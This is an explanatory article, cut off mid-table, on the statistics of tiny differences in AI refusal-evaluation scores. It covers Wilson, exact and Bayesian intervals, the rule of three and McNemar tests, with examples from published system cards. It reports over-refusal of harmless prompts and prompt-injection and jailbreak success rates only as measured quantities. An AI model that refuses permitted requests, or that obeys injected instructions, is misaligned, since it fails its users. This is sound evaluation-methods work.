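# Differences of 0.001 in refusal evaluations: statistical significance and practical size

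## What a refusal evaluation measures and how a difference of 0.001 arises

A refusal evaluation tests how a language model responds to unsafe prompts, which are requests that its developer's policy rules out. The tester sends the model a set of these prompts, and a grader labels each answer safe or unsafe. Testers often add harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, to check whether the model refuses requests it should fulfil. Developers publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model, usually as decimals between 0 and 1. Many of these results are now above 0.99, so two models, or two ways of training the same model, may differ by only 0.001.

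### From one prompt to a score

Suppose a prompt asks how to forge a prescription for an opioid. The model writes an answer, perhaps a refusal with a pointer to addiction services. The grader, nowadays usually another language model, compares the answer with the policy and labels it safe. Had the model explained how to get a forgery past a pharmacist, the label would have been unsafe. The tester records a 1 for safe or a 0 for unsafe, moves to the next prompt, and at the end divides the total by the number of answers:

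safe-response rate = safe answers ÷ all answers to unsafe prompts

failure rate = 1 − safe-response rate

One pass of a model over the whole prompt set is a run.

OpenAI's system card for its model o1 (2024) labels the safe-response rate "not_unsafe". The double negative is clumsy but accurate, because an answer can count as safe without being a refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a training method, safe-completions, that aims to make the model as helpful as the policy allows. For example, the model might explain a biology topic in general terms but leave out the detail that would make the answer dangerous. That answer and a flat refusal both score 1. By September 2026, the metric was called "safe completion rate" in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and covered the model's actions as well as its words.

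Evaluations also differ in what they count. For most of its tests, OpenAI labels the final response in a conversation, but for simulated mental-health conversations its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the share of all the model's messages that comply with policy. In a hundred conversations with ten model messages each, one noncompliant message lowers the score by 0.001 if the tester counts messages and by 0.01 if the tester counts conversations.

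Refusal evaluations include harmless prompts because a model that declined every request would have a perfect safe-response rate but be useless. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal. OpenAI tested o1 for it with prompts such as a request to translate "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish. Another prompt, from the public test set XSTest, asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. In the o1 card's test of requests that combined text and images, the older model GPT-4o scored higher than o1 on unsafe requests, 0.99 to 0.96, but it declined about half of the harmless ones, with a compliance rate of 0.48 against 0.96 for o1.

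### Decimals as counts

On 1,000 prompts, a safe-response rate of 0.990 means 10 failures and a rate of 0.991 means 9, so the difference is one answer. A single wrong label from the grader could create or erase it.

What one answer is worth depends on how many answers the tester scored.

| Answers scored | Value of one answer | Answers in a gap of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0.0033 | 0.3 |
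| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 2,200 | 0.00045 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 10 |

One answer out of 300 is about 0.0033 of the total, so a difference of 0.001 on 300 prompts has to come from the way the tester calculated or printed the score. Three runs on 300 prompts yield 900 answers, so if the tester averages over the runs, one extra failure changes the score by about 0.0011. Weighting can also produce the difference. If a category of 100 prompts makes up a tenth of the overall score, one answer in that category changes the overall score by exactly 0.001. Rounding can produce it even when every answer stays the same.

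The o1 card shows how both averaging and rounding can produce a difference of 0.001. One of its tests draws on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. For each category of harmful content, OpenAI took the 200 conversations whose last user message scored highest on its moderation classifier, an automatic detector of such content. One answer therefore changes a category score by 0.005, and every category score in the card's appendix is a multiple of 0.005. The overall score averages eleven categories, which makes 2,200 labels, so a difference of 0.001 in that score corresponds to about two answers. OpenAI printed o1's overall score as 0.979 in the appendix and as 0.98 in the main text, so rounding alone produced a difference of 0.001 between two reports of the same result.

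### Five statistical terms

The prompts in a test are a sample of the many more that people could write, and a model may answer the same prompt differently on a second try. Other prompts or other tries would have produced a somewhat different count of failures, so the measured rate is an estimate of the rate the model would show over all such prompts and answers.

The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. For a rate p measured on n separate prompts, each answered once, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. A rate of 0.990 on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.0031, which is about three times the gap between 0.990 and 0.991.

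A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. This does not mean that one particular interval, once calculated, has a 95% probability of containing the true value. The textbook formula takes the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, which here gives roughly 0.984 to 0.996, but it becomes unreliable as rates approach 1.

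A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models did not truly differ. Researchers call a difference statistically significant when its p-value falls below a threshold set beforehand, usually 0.05. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the p-value for 10 failures against 9 is 1. Nineteen failures cannot be split between two models more evenly than 10 and 9, so every possible split is at least as uneven as the observed one.

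Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. It rises with the number of prompts and the size of the difference. A test with low power will usually miss a small improvement, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

Effect size is how large a difference is, not how certain it is. Going from 10 failures to 9 out of 1,000 lowers the failure rate by 0.001 in absolute terms and by a tenth in relative terms. Both descriptions are correct, but the relative one makes the change seem larger. Going from 2 failures to 1 would be the same absolute change, but it would halve the failure rate.

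### How scores came to crowd near 1

OpenAI's o1 system card, published in December 2024, compares o1 with the earlier o1-preview, the smaller o1-mini, and GPT-4o on a "standard" set of prompts and a harder "challenging" set. OpenAI built the harder set because scores on the standard one were already close to the maximum.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set, safe-response rate | 0.99 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
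| Standard set, harmless requests fulfilled | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Challenging set, safe-response rate | 0.713 | 0.92 | 0.934 | 0.932 |

The apparent ranking of the models in the top row is fragile. OpenAI printed one of the four scores to three decimals and the others to two or fewer. The score of 1 for o1 is not a perfect record, because the appendix gives it 0.98 for sexual content involving minors and 0.99 for sensitive personal data. If the 1 was rounded to two decimals, the actual score could be anything from 0.995 upwards, which on 1,000 prompts would mean between zero and five failures. The main table also shows a gap of 0.005 between o1-preview and o1-mini, but averaging the twelve category scores in the appendix with equal weight gives 0.995 for both models. Different rounding or different numbers of prompts per category could explain the gap, but the category scores are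 themselves rounded, so it is not possible to tell which from the published figures.

The standard set was still useful for detecting large differences. On prompts about sexual exploitation, a version of o1-preview without its safety mitigations scored 0.57 and the version with them scored 0.97, a difference too large to need a significance test. But the set could no longer separate one well-trained model from another, whereas on the challenging set, GPT-4o's score differed from that of each o1 model by more than 0.2.

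Eight months later, in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI called the standard evaluation "relatively saturated". On a saturated evaluation, nearly every model scores close to the maximum, so the score hardly changes when a model improves. OpenAI wrote that the set no longer gave a useful signal of incremental change and that it planned to stop publishing it. It also attributed a slightly lower score for GPT-5's reasoning model on personal data to "natural noise in the evaluation". OpenAI replaced the set with Production Benchmarks, a collection of conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT. Both collections cover several languages, but the new conversations mostly have several rounds of question and answer, which give a model more chances to make a mistake.

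By April 2026 the harder collection had begun to fill up in places as well. OpenAI explains in the GPT-5.5 card that it built Production Benchmarks around cases its existing models did not yet handle ideally, so the error rates run above those on average user traffic. Some categories still spread the models out. On harassment, scores range from 0.706 for the reasoning version of GPT-5.1 to 0.822 for GPT-5.5. But the row for nonviolent illicit behaviour, which concerns help with wrongdoing that involves no violence, looks much like the old standard set:

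| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.990 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.993 |

The table gives rates without prompt counts, but possible counts can be inferred from the decimals. If all four models answered the same prompts once and each answer counted equally, the smallest set that can produce both 0.990 and 0.993 has 286 prompts. With 286 to 307 prompts, the four rates in the row correspond to 3, 2, 0 and 2 failures. Larger sets also fit (400 prompts would give 4, 3, 0 and 3), so these counts are only a reconstruction. With the smallest set, the fall from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is a difference of two answers, and the rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is a difference of one.

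The same calculation for the violence row, with scores of 0.800, 0.877, 0.831 and 0.846, gives a minimum of 65 prompts. If the set has 65 prompts, one answer changes the score by 0.015. The effect of a single answer may differ almost fivefold between two rows of the same table, though both are printed to three decimals. A set of 65 prompts is too small to justify the precision of a third decimal. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performs on par with GPT-5.4 across the table and that the declines in most categories are not statistically significant.

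OpenAI kept the Production Benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and repeated that the standard tests had become saturated. It also warned against comparing scores across system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. The safe-response rates of 0.995 in the o1 card and 0.993 in the GPT-5.5 card come from different prompts, so the gap between them doesn't measure a difference between the models.

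Tests of other safety properties have also become saturated. OpenAI withdrew two older tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models had saturated them. On a newer test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, against 96.23% for its predecessor. On the companion test, in which users try to override higher-priority instructions, Astra scored 99.99%. A difference of 0.001 would be ten times the remaining failure rate of one in ten thousand.

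Two later OpenAI documents, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update of October 7, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), of October 26, each have a section on evaluations with challenging prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as reporting a decline in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI responded by adjusting where the two new models refuse high-risk requests. Such an adjustment can change the safe-response rate and over-refusal together, so it helps to read the two scores side by side even when both changes are tiny.

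Some refusal evaluations show large differences between models. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts in an outside test and correctly answered 99% of the safe ones, while the best systems refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. A difference of 0.001 is negligible compared with that gap of some 24 percentage points. Such small differences become a problem in tests where almost every answer is already safe.

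When two models score 0.991 and 0.990 on a refusal evaluation, a reader needs to know whether the difference would persist with fresh prompts and fresh answers, and whether it is large enough to matter to the people who use the model, attack it or decide whether to release it. These questions need separate answers. With a million prompts per model, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of 0.001, but the gap might still not change anyone's decision. A test with a thousand prompts per model could easily miss a reduction in dangerous answers that users would care about.

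## Confidence intervals when almost every answer is safe

The textbook confidence interval is unreliable for rates close to 1 because it treats chance errors as symmetric and estimates their size from the few failures in the test. Other intervals are more reliable when failures are rare.

### The textbook interval

The formula for the standard error follows from the spread of a single answer. Since a safe answer scores 1 and an unsafe one 0, the true probability of a safe answer, p, is also the average score. A safe answer lies 1 − p above the average and occurs with probability p. An unsafe answer lies p below the average and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

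p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent answers add, so the total score of n answers has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n turns it into a rate and divides the variance by n², so the rate has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that variance, with the measured rate in place of the unknown p.

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve, so a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed average. For 990 safe answers in 1,000, the standard error is 0.0031 and the half-width of the interval is about 0.006, six times the difference between 0.990 and 0.991. Because the half-width shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, reducing it to 0.001 would take about 38,000 prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends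 intervals based on the central limit theorem for language model evaluations in general.

A bell curve is symmetric, but a safe-response rate close to 1 has much more room below it than above. With 999 safe answers in 1,000, the formula gives an interval of 0.9970 to 1.0010, even though no rate can exceed 1. On any test set of realistic size, the upper end exceeds 1 whenever there are one to three failures. The result is worse with no failures, because the measured rate is 1, the standard error is √(1 × 0 ÷ n) = 0, and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the model were certain never to fail. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed scores, has the same problem, because every sample from a list of ones consists of ones.

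Suppose a model's true safe-response rate is 0.999. In about 37% of tests with 1,000 prompts, it will have no failures, and the textbook 95% interval will then contain only the value 1 and miss the true rate. Across all possible outcomes, the interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

### Intervals that work near 1

The Wilson interval fixes most of this with a small change. For each candidate value of the true rate, it uses the standard error that this candidate implies, and it keeps the candidates that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate. A true rate of 0.998 has a standard error above zero even if the test happened to produce no failures, so the interval can't collapse. With p̂ for the measured rate and z = 1.96, the solution is

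centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z ÷ (1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)

For 990 safe answers in 1,000, the centre is (0.990 + 0.00192) ÷ 1.00384 = 0.9881 and the half-width is 0.0064, so the interval runs from 0.982 to 0.995. For 991 safe answers, it runs from 0.983 to 0.995. The centre is slightly below the measured rate because the formula has roughly the effect of adding two safe and two unsafe answers to the data.

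The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures, rather than a bell curve. For 10 failures in 1,000, the upper limit is 1.83%, the failure rate at which 10 or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower limit is 0.48%, the rate at which 10 or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%. The exact interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time whatever that value is, but it is often wider than it needs to be.

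A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate of safe answers was before the test. Updating a beta prior only requires adding the counts to its parameters, so Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + safe answers, b + failures). The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After 990 safe answers and 10 failures, it becomes Beta(991, 11), and the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 0.9817 to 0.9945. If the prior is reasonable, a reader can say the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this range, which an ordinary confidence interval does not allow.

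| Safe answers in 1,000 | Textbook | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 0.9838 to 0.9962 | 0.9817 to 0.9946 | 0.9817 to 0.9952 | 0.9817 to 0.9945 |
| 991 | 0.9851 to 0.9969 | 0.9830 to 0.9953 | 0.9830 to 0.9959 | 0.9830 to 0.9952 |
| 999 | 0.9970 to 1.0010 | 0.9944 to 0.9998 | 0.9944 to 1.0000 | 0.9944 to 0.9998 |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 0.9962 to 1 | 0.9963 to 1 | 0.9963 to 1.0000 |

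The intervals for 990 and 991 overlap almost entirely under all four methods. Judging whether two models differ requires analyzing the difference itself, and Miller recommends a paired calculation for this. The choice of method matters more in the last two rows. If the true rate is 0.999, the Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior each contain it in about 92% of tests with 1,000 prompts, while the exact interval does so in about 98%. Wilson is a sensible default, but the exact interval is safer when missing a high failure rate would have serious consequences.

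Wilson intervals appear in current research, but the usual ± notation doesn't suit them because they aren't centred on the observed rate. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, trained models to commit to a decision, such as complying or refusing, before writing a reply. On one set of 500 conversations, a trained model responded safely in 99.2% (±0.9), which, read literally, gives an upper limit of 100.1%. The Wilson interval for 496 safe answers in 500 runs from 98.0% to 99.7%, with a half-width of 0.9 points around a centre of 98.8%.

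### No failures and the rule of three

When a test finds no failures, there is a simple way to work out how high the failure rate could still be. If the true failure rate is q, the probability that n independent answers are all safe is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Any higher failure rate would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

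| Clean answers | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

To show that a failure rate is below 0.001, a tester needs about 3,000 answers with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure. These figures put the whole 5% risk of error on one side, since the failure rate can't be below zero. The exact interval in the earlier table allows 2.5% on each side even when there are no failures, so its upper limit is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n.

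Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in a test about elections, which included requests to spread false information about how to vote. By the rule of three, its true failure rate on such requests could be as high as 1%, ten times the difference of 0.001. A model that failed on one such request in 200 would still get a perfect score in about 22% of tests of this size. Haiku 5.5 had a perfect score both through the API and on claude.ai, but those 600 safe answers were to the same 300 requests, so the upper limit on its failure rate with new requests stays closer to 1% than to 0.5%.

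The same test had 300 legitimate requests, which Anthropic says include help with campaign content. Haiku 5.5 refused one of them (0.33%). The textbook interval for this over-refusal rate runs from −0.3% to 1.0%, and the Wilson interval from 0.06% to 1.9%. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Anthropic describes this one-request difference as within the margin of error, which is almost certainly correct.

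With so few failures, a Bayesian result depends noticeably on the prior. After 300 clean answers, a uniform prior gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.99%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and lowers that limit to 0.64%. Both priors are reasonable, but a developer who chose between them after seeing the result could make the model look safer by reporting a limit about a third lower.

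Some system cards report perfect scores without an interval. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 99.95% (±0.05%) on harmful requests about child safety, but gives Opus 5 100% with no interval. A perfect score is also uncertain, and a reader who knew the number of prompts could estimate that uncertainty with the rule of three.

### How many prompts the textbook interval needs

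Miller's advice seems to conflict with *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025). Miller considers the central limit theorem (CLT) applicable to any evaluation with many questions and scores of finite variance, and thinks bootstrapping is unnecessary in simple cases. Bowyer and colleagues showed that CLT-based intervals perform very poorly on small, specialised benchmarks, where they usually greatly understate the uncertainty. They recommend other frequentist and Bayesian methods, which they describe as easy to implement.

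Both papers accept the textbook method for benchmarks with thousands of examples, and Miller's condition of "a large number of questions" excludes very small ones. They differ over sets in between. The full title of Bowyer and colleagues' 2025 paper warns against using the central limit theorem with fewer than "a few hundred datapoints", but one of Miller's worked examples is a coding test with 164 questions.

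For refusal evaluations, a limit on the number of prompts is not strict enough. What matters is how many failures the test can expect, as the binomial distribution shows:

| True safe-response rate | Prompts | Expected failures | How often the textbook 95% interval captures the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 93% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 10 | 93% |
| 0.999 | 10,000 | 10 | 93% |
| 0.99 | 300 | 3 | 80% |
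| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |

The textbook interval is only slightly too narrow when ten failures are expected, whether the set has 100 prompts or 10,000, but it is badly wrong when only one is expected, even on a set of 1,000. It works fairly well in Miller's 164-question example because the fictional model scores 83.6%, which means about 27 wrong answers. Switching to a Wilson interval there would move each end by less than one percentage point. A safety test with 1,000 prompts and one failure needs one of the other methods, even though it is large by the standards of the debate.

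### Prompts that come in groups

All these formulas assume that the answers are independent. Test sets often break this assumption, because a tester can write one harmful request and then rephrase or translate it several times. A model that mishandles the original will probably mishandle some of the variants too, so ten variants carry less information than ten unrelated requests.

Suppose that 1,000 prompts consist of 100 requests in ten variants each, and that the scores of two variants of the same request have a correlation of 0.3. For groups of m prompts with correlation ρ, the variance of the overall rate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

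design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

The 1,000 prompts then carry about as much information as 1,000 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 270 independent ones. For a rate of 0.990, the standard error rises from 0.0031 to 0.0061 and the 95% half-width from 0.006 to 0.012. Under the rule of three, we would need roughly 11,000 answers without a failure, instead of 3,000, to bound the failure rate below 0.001.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic, at least for tests of ability. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without an adjustment for groups. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the adjusted standard error was 1.88 times the unadjusted one, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The correlation may be different for refusals,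 so testers have to measure it on their own prompts.

Miller's adjustment accounts for groups of related prompts by measuring whether the scores within a group deviate from the average together. When failures are rare, the result depends almost entirely on how they are spread across groups. If ten failures in 1,000 prompts fall on ten different requests, the adjustment hardly changes the standard error, but if all ten are variants of one request, the standard error roughly triples. Ma and colleagues instead account for groups in their average safety score by bootstrapping whole groups of conversations that share the same harmful behaviour.

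The Opus 5 card reports an extreme case, a prompt injection test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. Without extended reasoning, 0.39% of the attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 0.43% when an additional safeguard was switched on. Anthropic explains that this increase is one extra success among 2,800 attempts and can't be distinguished from noise. In both conditions, all the successes came from a single scenario. The standard error of the 0.39% rate is 0.12 percentage points if the 2,800 attempts are treated as independent, but 0.39 points, as large as the rate itself, if the independent units are the 14 scenarios.

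### What a published ± means

A ± after a score can mean one standard error or the half-width of a 95% interval, which is almost twice as wide. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that a range of one standard error on either side captures the true value only about 68% of the time, though people tend to treat such ranges as nearly certain. He found that when AI companies plot error bars, they mostly plot standard errors and often don't label them. He recommends clearly labeled 95% intervals. Miller, who wrote his paper at Anthropic, suggests printing the standard error in parentheses with the score, so a reader who knows that convention could easily misread a ± in an Anthropic system card.

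Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 reports a safe-response rate of 98.76% (±0.29%) on English requests that violate its policy. Rearranging the formula for the standard error shows how many independent answers each meaning implies:

n = p(1 − p) ÷ (standard error)²

| If ±0.29% is | Standard error | Implied answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| a 95% half-width | 0.148 points | about 5,600 | 98.47% to 99.05% |
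| one standard error | 0.29 points | about 1,460 | 98.19% to 99.33% |

The section with the refusal results doesn't define the ±, but there is good evidence that it is the half-width of a 95% confidence interval. Chart captions elsewhere in the addendum label their error bars as 95% confidence intervals. The over-refusal table also includes a rate of 0.04% (±0.10%). When scores are never negative, the ordinary standard error of their average can't be larger than the average, so ±0.10% can't be one standard error. It is also larger than 1.96 standard errors could be, which suggests that Anthropic used a different kind of interval for these very low rates, perhaps one like the Wilson interval.

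The system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, supports the same reading. Anthropic ran 93 test conversations ten times each across ten areas of risk, or about 93 runs per area. Opus 4.1 failed in 13% (±7%) of the runs on violent extremism and 22% (±8%) of those on deadly weapons. With 93 independent runs, the 95% half-widths would be 6.8 and 8.4 points, which match the printed figures after rounding, while the standard errors would be only about half as large. But each area has only about nine different conversations, so treating the repeated runs as independent probably makes these ranges too narrow.

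Anthropic may not have calculated the ± in the same way every time. Its May 2025 system card for Claude 4 describes tens of thousands of test prompts per model in several languages, and gives Claude Opus 4 a safe-response rate of 98.43% (±0.30%). Even if that ± is a 95% half-width, it corresponds to only about 6,600 independent answers. Adjusting for translated prompts could explain why this is lower than the number of prompts, as could weighting categories unequally.

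Each overall score is the average of a score with standard reasoning and one with extended reasoning. If the two scores were independent, the overall ± would be half the square root of the sum of their squared ± values. For Opus 4 in May, ±0.40 and ±0.26 would combine to ±0.24, but the card gives ±0.30, as one would expect if the same prompts tend to cause trouble in both modes. This suggests that the May figure makes some allowance for that overlap. For Opus 4.1 in August, ±0.46 and ±0.36 combine to ±0.29, exactly the figure in the addendum. If the August test also used the same prompts in both modes, the true uncertainty for Opus 4.1 is somewhat larger.

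Even at face value, a margin of ±0.29 percentage points is nearly three times a difference of 0.001, or 0.1 points. The Opus 5 card lists 96.34% with a smaller margin, ±0.16%, for a test that covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. If that margin is the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, it implies about 53,000 independent answers, and it is still larger than 0.1 points.

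## Comparing two models and the number of prompts needed

Comparing two models involves the chance errors in both scores, which may partly cancel if the models answered the same prompts. A tester needs about 8,000 prompts or about 148,000 to detect a difference of 0.001, depending on how much the errors cancel.

### Separate prompts for each model

Suppose two developers each test their own model on their own sample of prompts. The errors in the two scores are then independent, so their variances add:

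standard error of the difference = √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B)

With rates of 0.990 and 0.991 and 1,000 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0043. The difference of 0.001 is less than a quarter of that, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.0075 to 0.0095.

The same formula shows how many prompts would be enough. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Over many repeated tests, the observed differences scatter around the true difference δ, and about 80% of them lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below δ. For 80% power, that point has to coincide with the threshold, so δ must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for the number of prompts per model gives

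n = 7.85 × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] ÷ δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. For a true difference of 0.001, the results are:

| True safe-response rates | Prompts per model | Expected failures | Reduction in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 and 0.501 | 3,900,000 | 1,962,000 and 1,958,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.900 and 0.901 | 1,400,000 | 140,700 and 139,200 | 1% |
| 0.990 and 0.991 | 148,000 | 1,480 and 1,330 | 10% |
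| 0.995 and 0.996 | 70,000 | 350 and 280 | 20% |
| 0.998 and 0.999 | 23,500 | 47 and 24 | 50% |

The starting rate matters so much because the number of failures fluctuates less when failures are rare. On 23,500 prompts, a difference of 0.001 is about 24 failures whatever the starting rate. For a model that fails half the time, the count typically varies by about 77 from one sample of prompts to the next, so a difference of 24 is hard to distinguish from chance. For a model with a rate of 0.998, the count varies by only about 7.

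Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how well published test suites could detect a drop in a model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a change five times as large as 0.001. A two-sided test with 80% power would need 4,670 prompts per model, which matches the formula above. None of the eight suites Kaur examined is that large. In simulations, the probability of detecting the improvement ranged from 15% with the 250 prompts of XSTest to 59% with the 2,100 questions of SafetyBench. It was 23% for AdvBench and 19% for HarmBench, two widely cited collections of harmful requests. These percentages reflect the suites' size, not their quality. Kaur assumed the failure rates, and two of the suites don't measure responses to unsafe prompts, because the XSTest prompts are harmless and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

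With 2,100 prompts per model, a test would have a power of only about 6% for a change from 0.990 to 0.991. A test that could not detect any difference would still have a power of 5%, which is its false alarm rate. With 1,000 prompts per model, the rate would have to rise from 0.990 to about 0.999 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Kaur also points out that comparing two models is harder than bounding the failure rate of one. About 300 answers with no failures are enough to put one model's failure rate below 1%, but a tester would need more than ten times as many answers to show that a second model fails half as often.

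### The same prompts for both models

Developers can usually do better than this, because they can send both models the same prompts and compare the answers one by one. Suppose model A answers 990 of 1,000 prompts safely and model B answers 991 safely. The results might look like this:

| | B safe | B unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A safe | 987 | b = 3 |
| A unsafe | c = 4 | 6 |

The 987 prompts that both models handled and the 6 that neither did contribute equally to the two scores. The whole difference comes from the seven discordant prompts, which only one of the models answered safely:

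difference = (c − b) ÷ n = (4 − 3) ÷ 1,000 = 0.001

The two scores alone don't determine b and c. There would be one discordant prompt if model B's nine failures were all among model A's ten, and 19 if the models had no failures in common. A reader therefore can't run a paired test from a system card that prints only 0.990 and 0.991, although the developer has the data for one.

The standard paired test for answers of this kind goes back to the statistician Quinn McNemar, who published it in 1947. If the two models are equally safe overall, a discordant prompt is as likely to favour A as B, so the discordant prompts behave like tosses of a fair coin. The exact form of the test calculates how often that many tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed b and c. With m discordant prompts and k as the smaller of the two counts, the two-sided p-value is

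p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k)] ÷ 2^m

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the m prompts, and any result above 1 counts as 1. A split of 4 to 3 gives p = 1. A split of 8 to 1 gives 2 × (1 + 9) ÷ 512 = 0.039. McNemar's original version instead compares (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) with a chi-square distribution, which is an approximation and becomes rough when there are few discordant prompts.

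The test also works for one model under two conditions. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) used the exact version to compare each model's responses to the same 100 prompts in English and Somali. A discordant pair was a prompt that the model refused in only one of the two languages.

### Why 6,000 prompts is the minimum

In the exact two-sided test, the p-value for m discordant prompts is smallest when they all favour the same model, and it is then 2 ÷ 2^m. Five such prompts give 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05, and six give 0.031. A significant difference therefore requires at least six discordant prompts. If some prompts favour the other model, one model must lead by more than six for the difference to be significant.

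With one answer per prompt, a lead of six prompts is a difference of 0.001 only if the set has 6,000 prompts. On any smaller set, an observed difference of 0.001 means a lead of five prompts or fewer, which can't be significant. The number of prompts required rises quickly once the models disagree in both directions:

| Discordant prompts | Most even split with p below 0.05 | p | Prompts for which this lead equals 0.001 |
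|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 0.031 | 6,000 |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 0.039 | 7,000 |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 0.039 | 8,000 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 0.041 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 33 to 17 | 0.033 | 16,000 |
| 100 | 61 to 39 | 0.035 | 22,000 |

For a difference of 0.001 on 6,000 prompts to be statistically significant, the better model has to pass six prompts that the other model fails, and fail none that the other passes. If a developer rounds both scores to three decimals, a reported difference of 0.001 can be an actual difference of almost 0.002, and a little over 3,000 prompts could then be enough.

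The minimum also depends on the choice of test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and no true difference. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test's false positive rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it is stricter than its nominal level and misses more true differences. The paper advises against it and recommends the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided exact p-value. The mid-p test's false positive rate never exceeded 5% in these scenarios, although it isn't guaranteed to stay within that limit in others.

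Under the mid-p test, five discordant prompts, all in the same direction, give p = 0.031, and the minimum falls to 5,000 prompts. Under McNemar's original approximation, four are enough (p = 0.046). When a result depends on which of these tests the developer chose, it is safer to treat it as undecided. With 1,000 prompts, a difference of 0.001 is not significant under any version of the test.

These counts hold only if the prompts are unrelated. If the six discordant prompts are one request in six languages, the evidence comes from a single request, and the p-value of 0.031 is far too small.

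### How often the models disagree

The 6,000 prompts are a minimum for an observed difference. To plan a test, we also need to know how much the paired difference varies by chance. Give each prompt a value of +1 if only model B answers it safely, −1 if only model A does, and 0 if the models agree. The average of these values is the difference δ. Their squares are 1 for discordant prompts and 0 for all others, so the average square is the discordant share, written ψ. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and the standard error is therefore

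√((ψ − δ²) ÷ n)

For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of prompts is approximately

n = 7.85 × (ψ − δ²) ÷ δ²

When δ is 0.001, δ² is so small that the discordant share practically decides the result. The following figures are for true rates of 0.990 and 0.991:

| Discordant share | Only A safe | Only B safe | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
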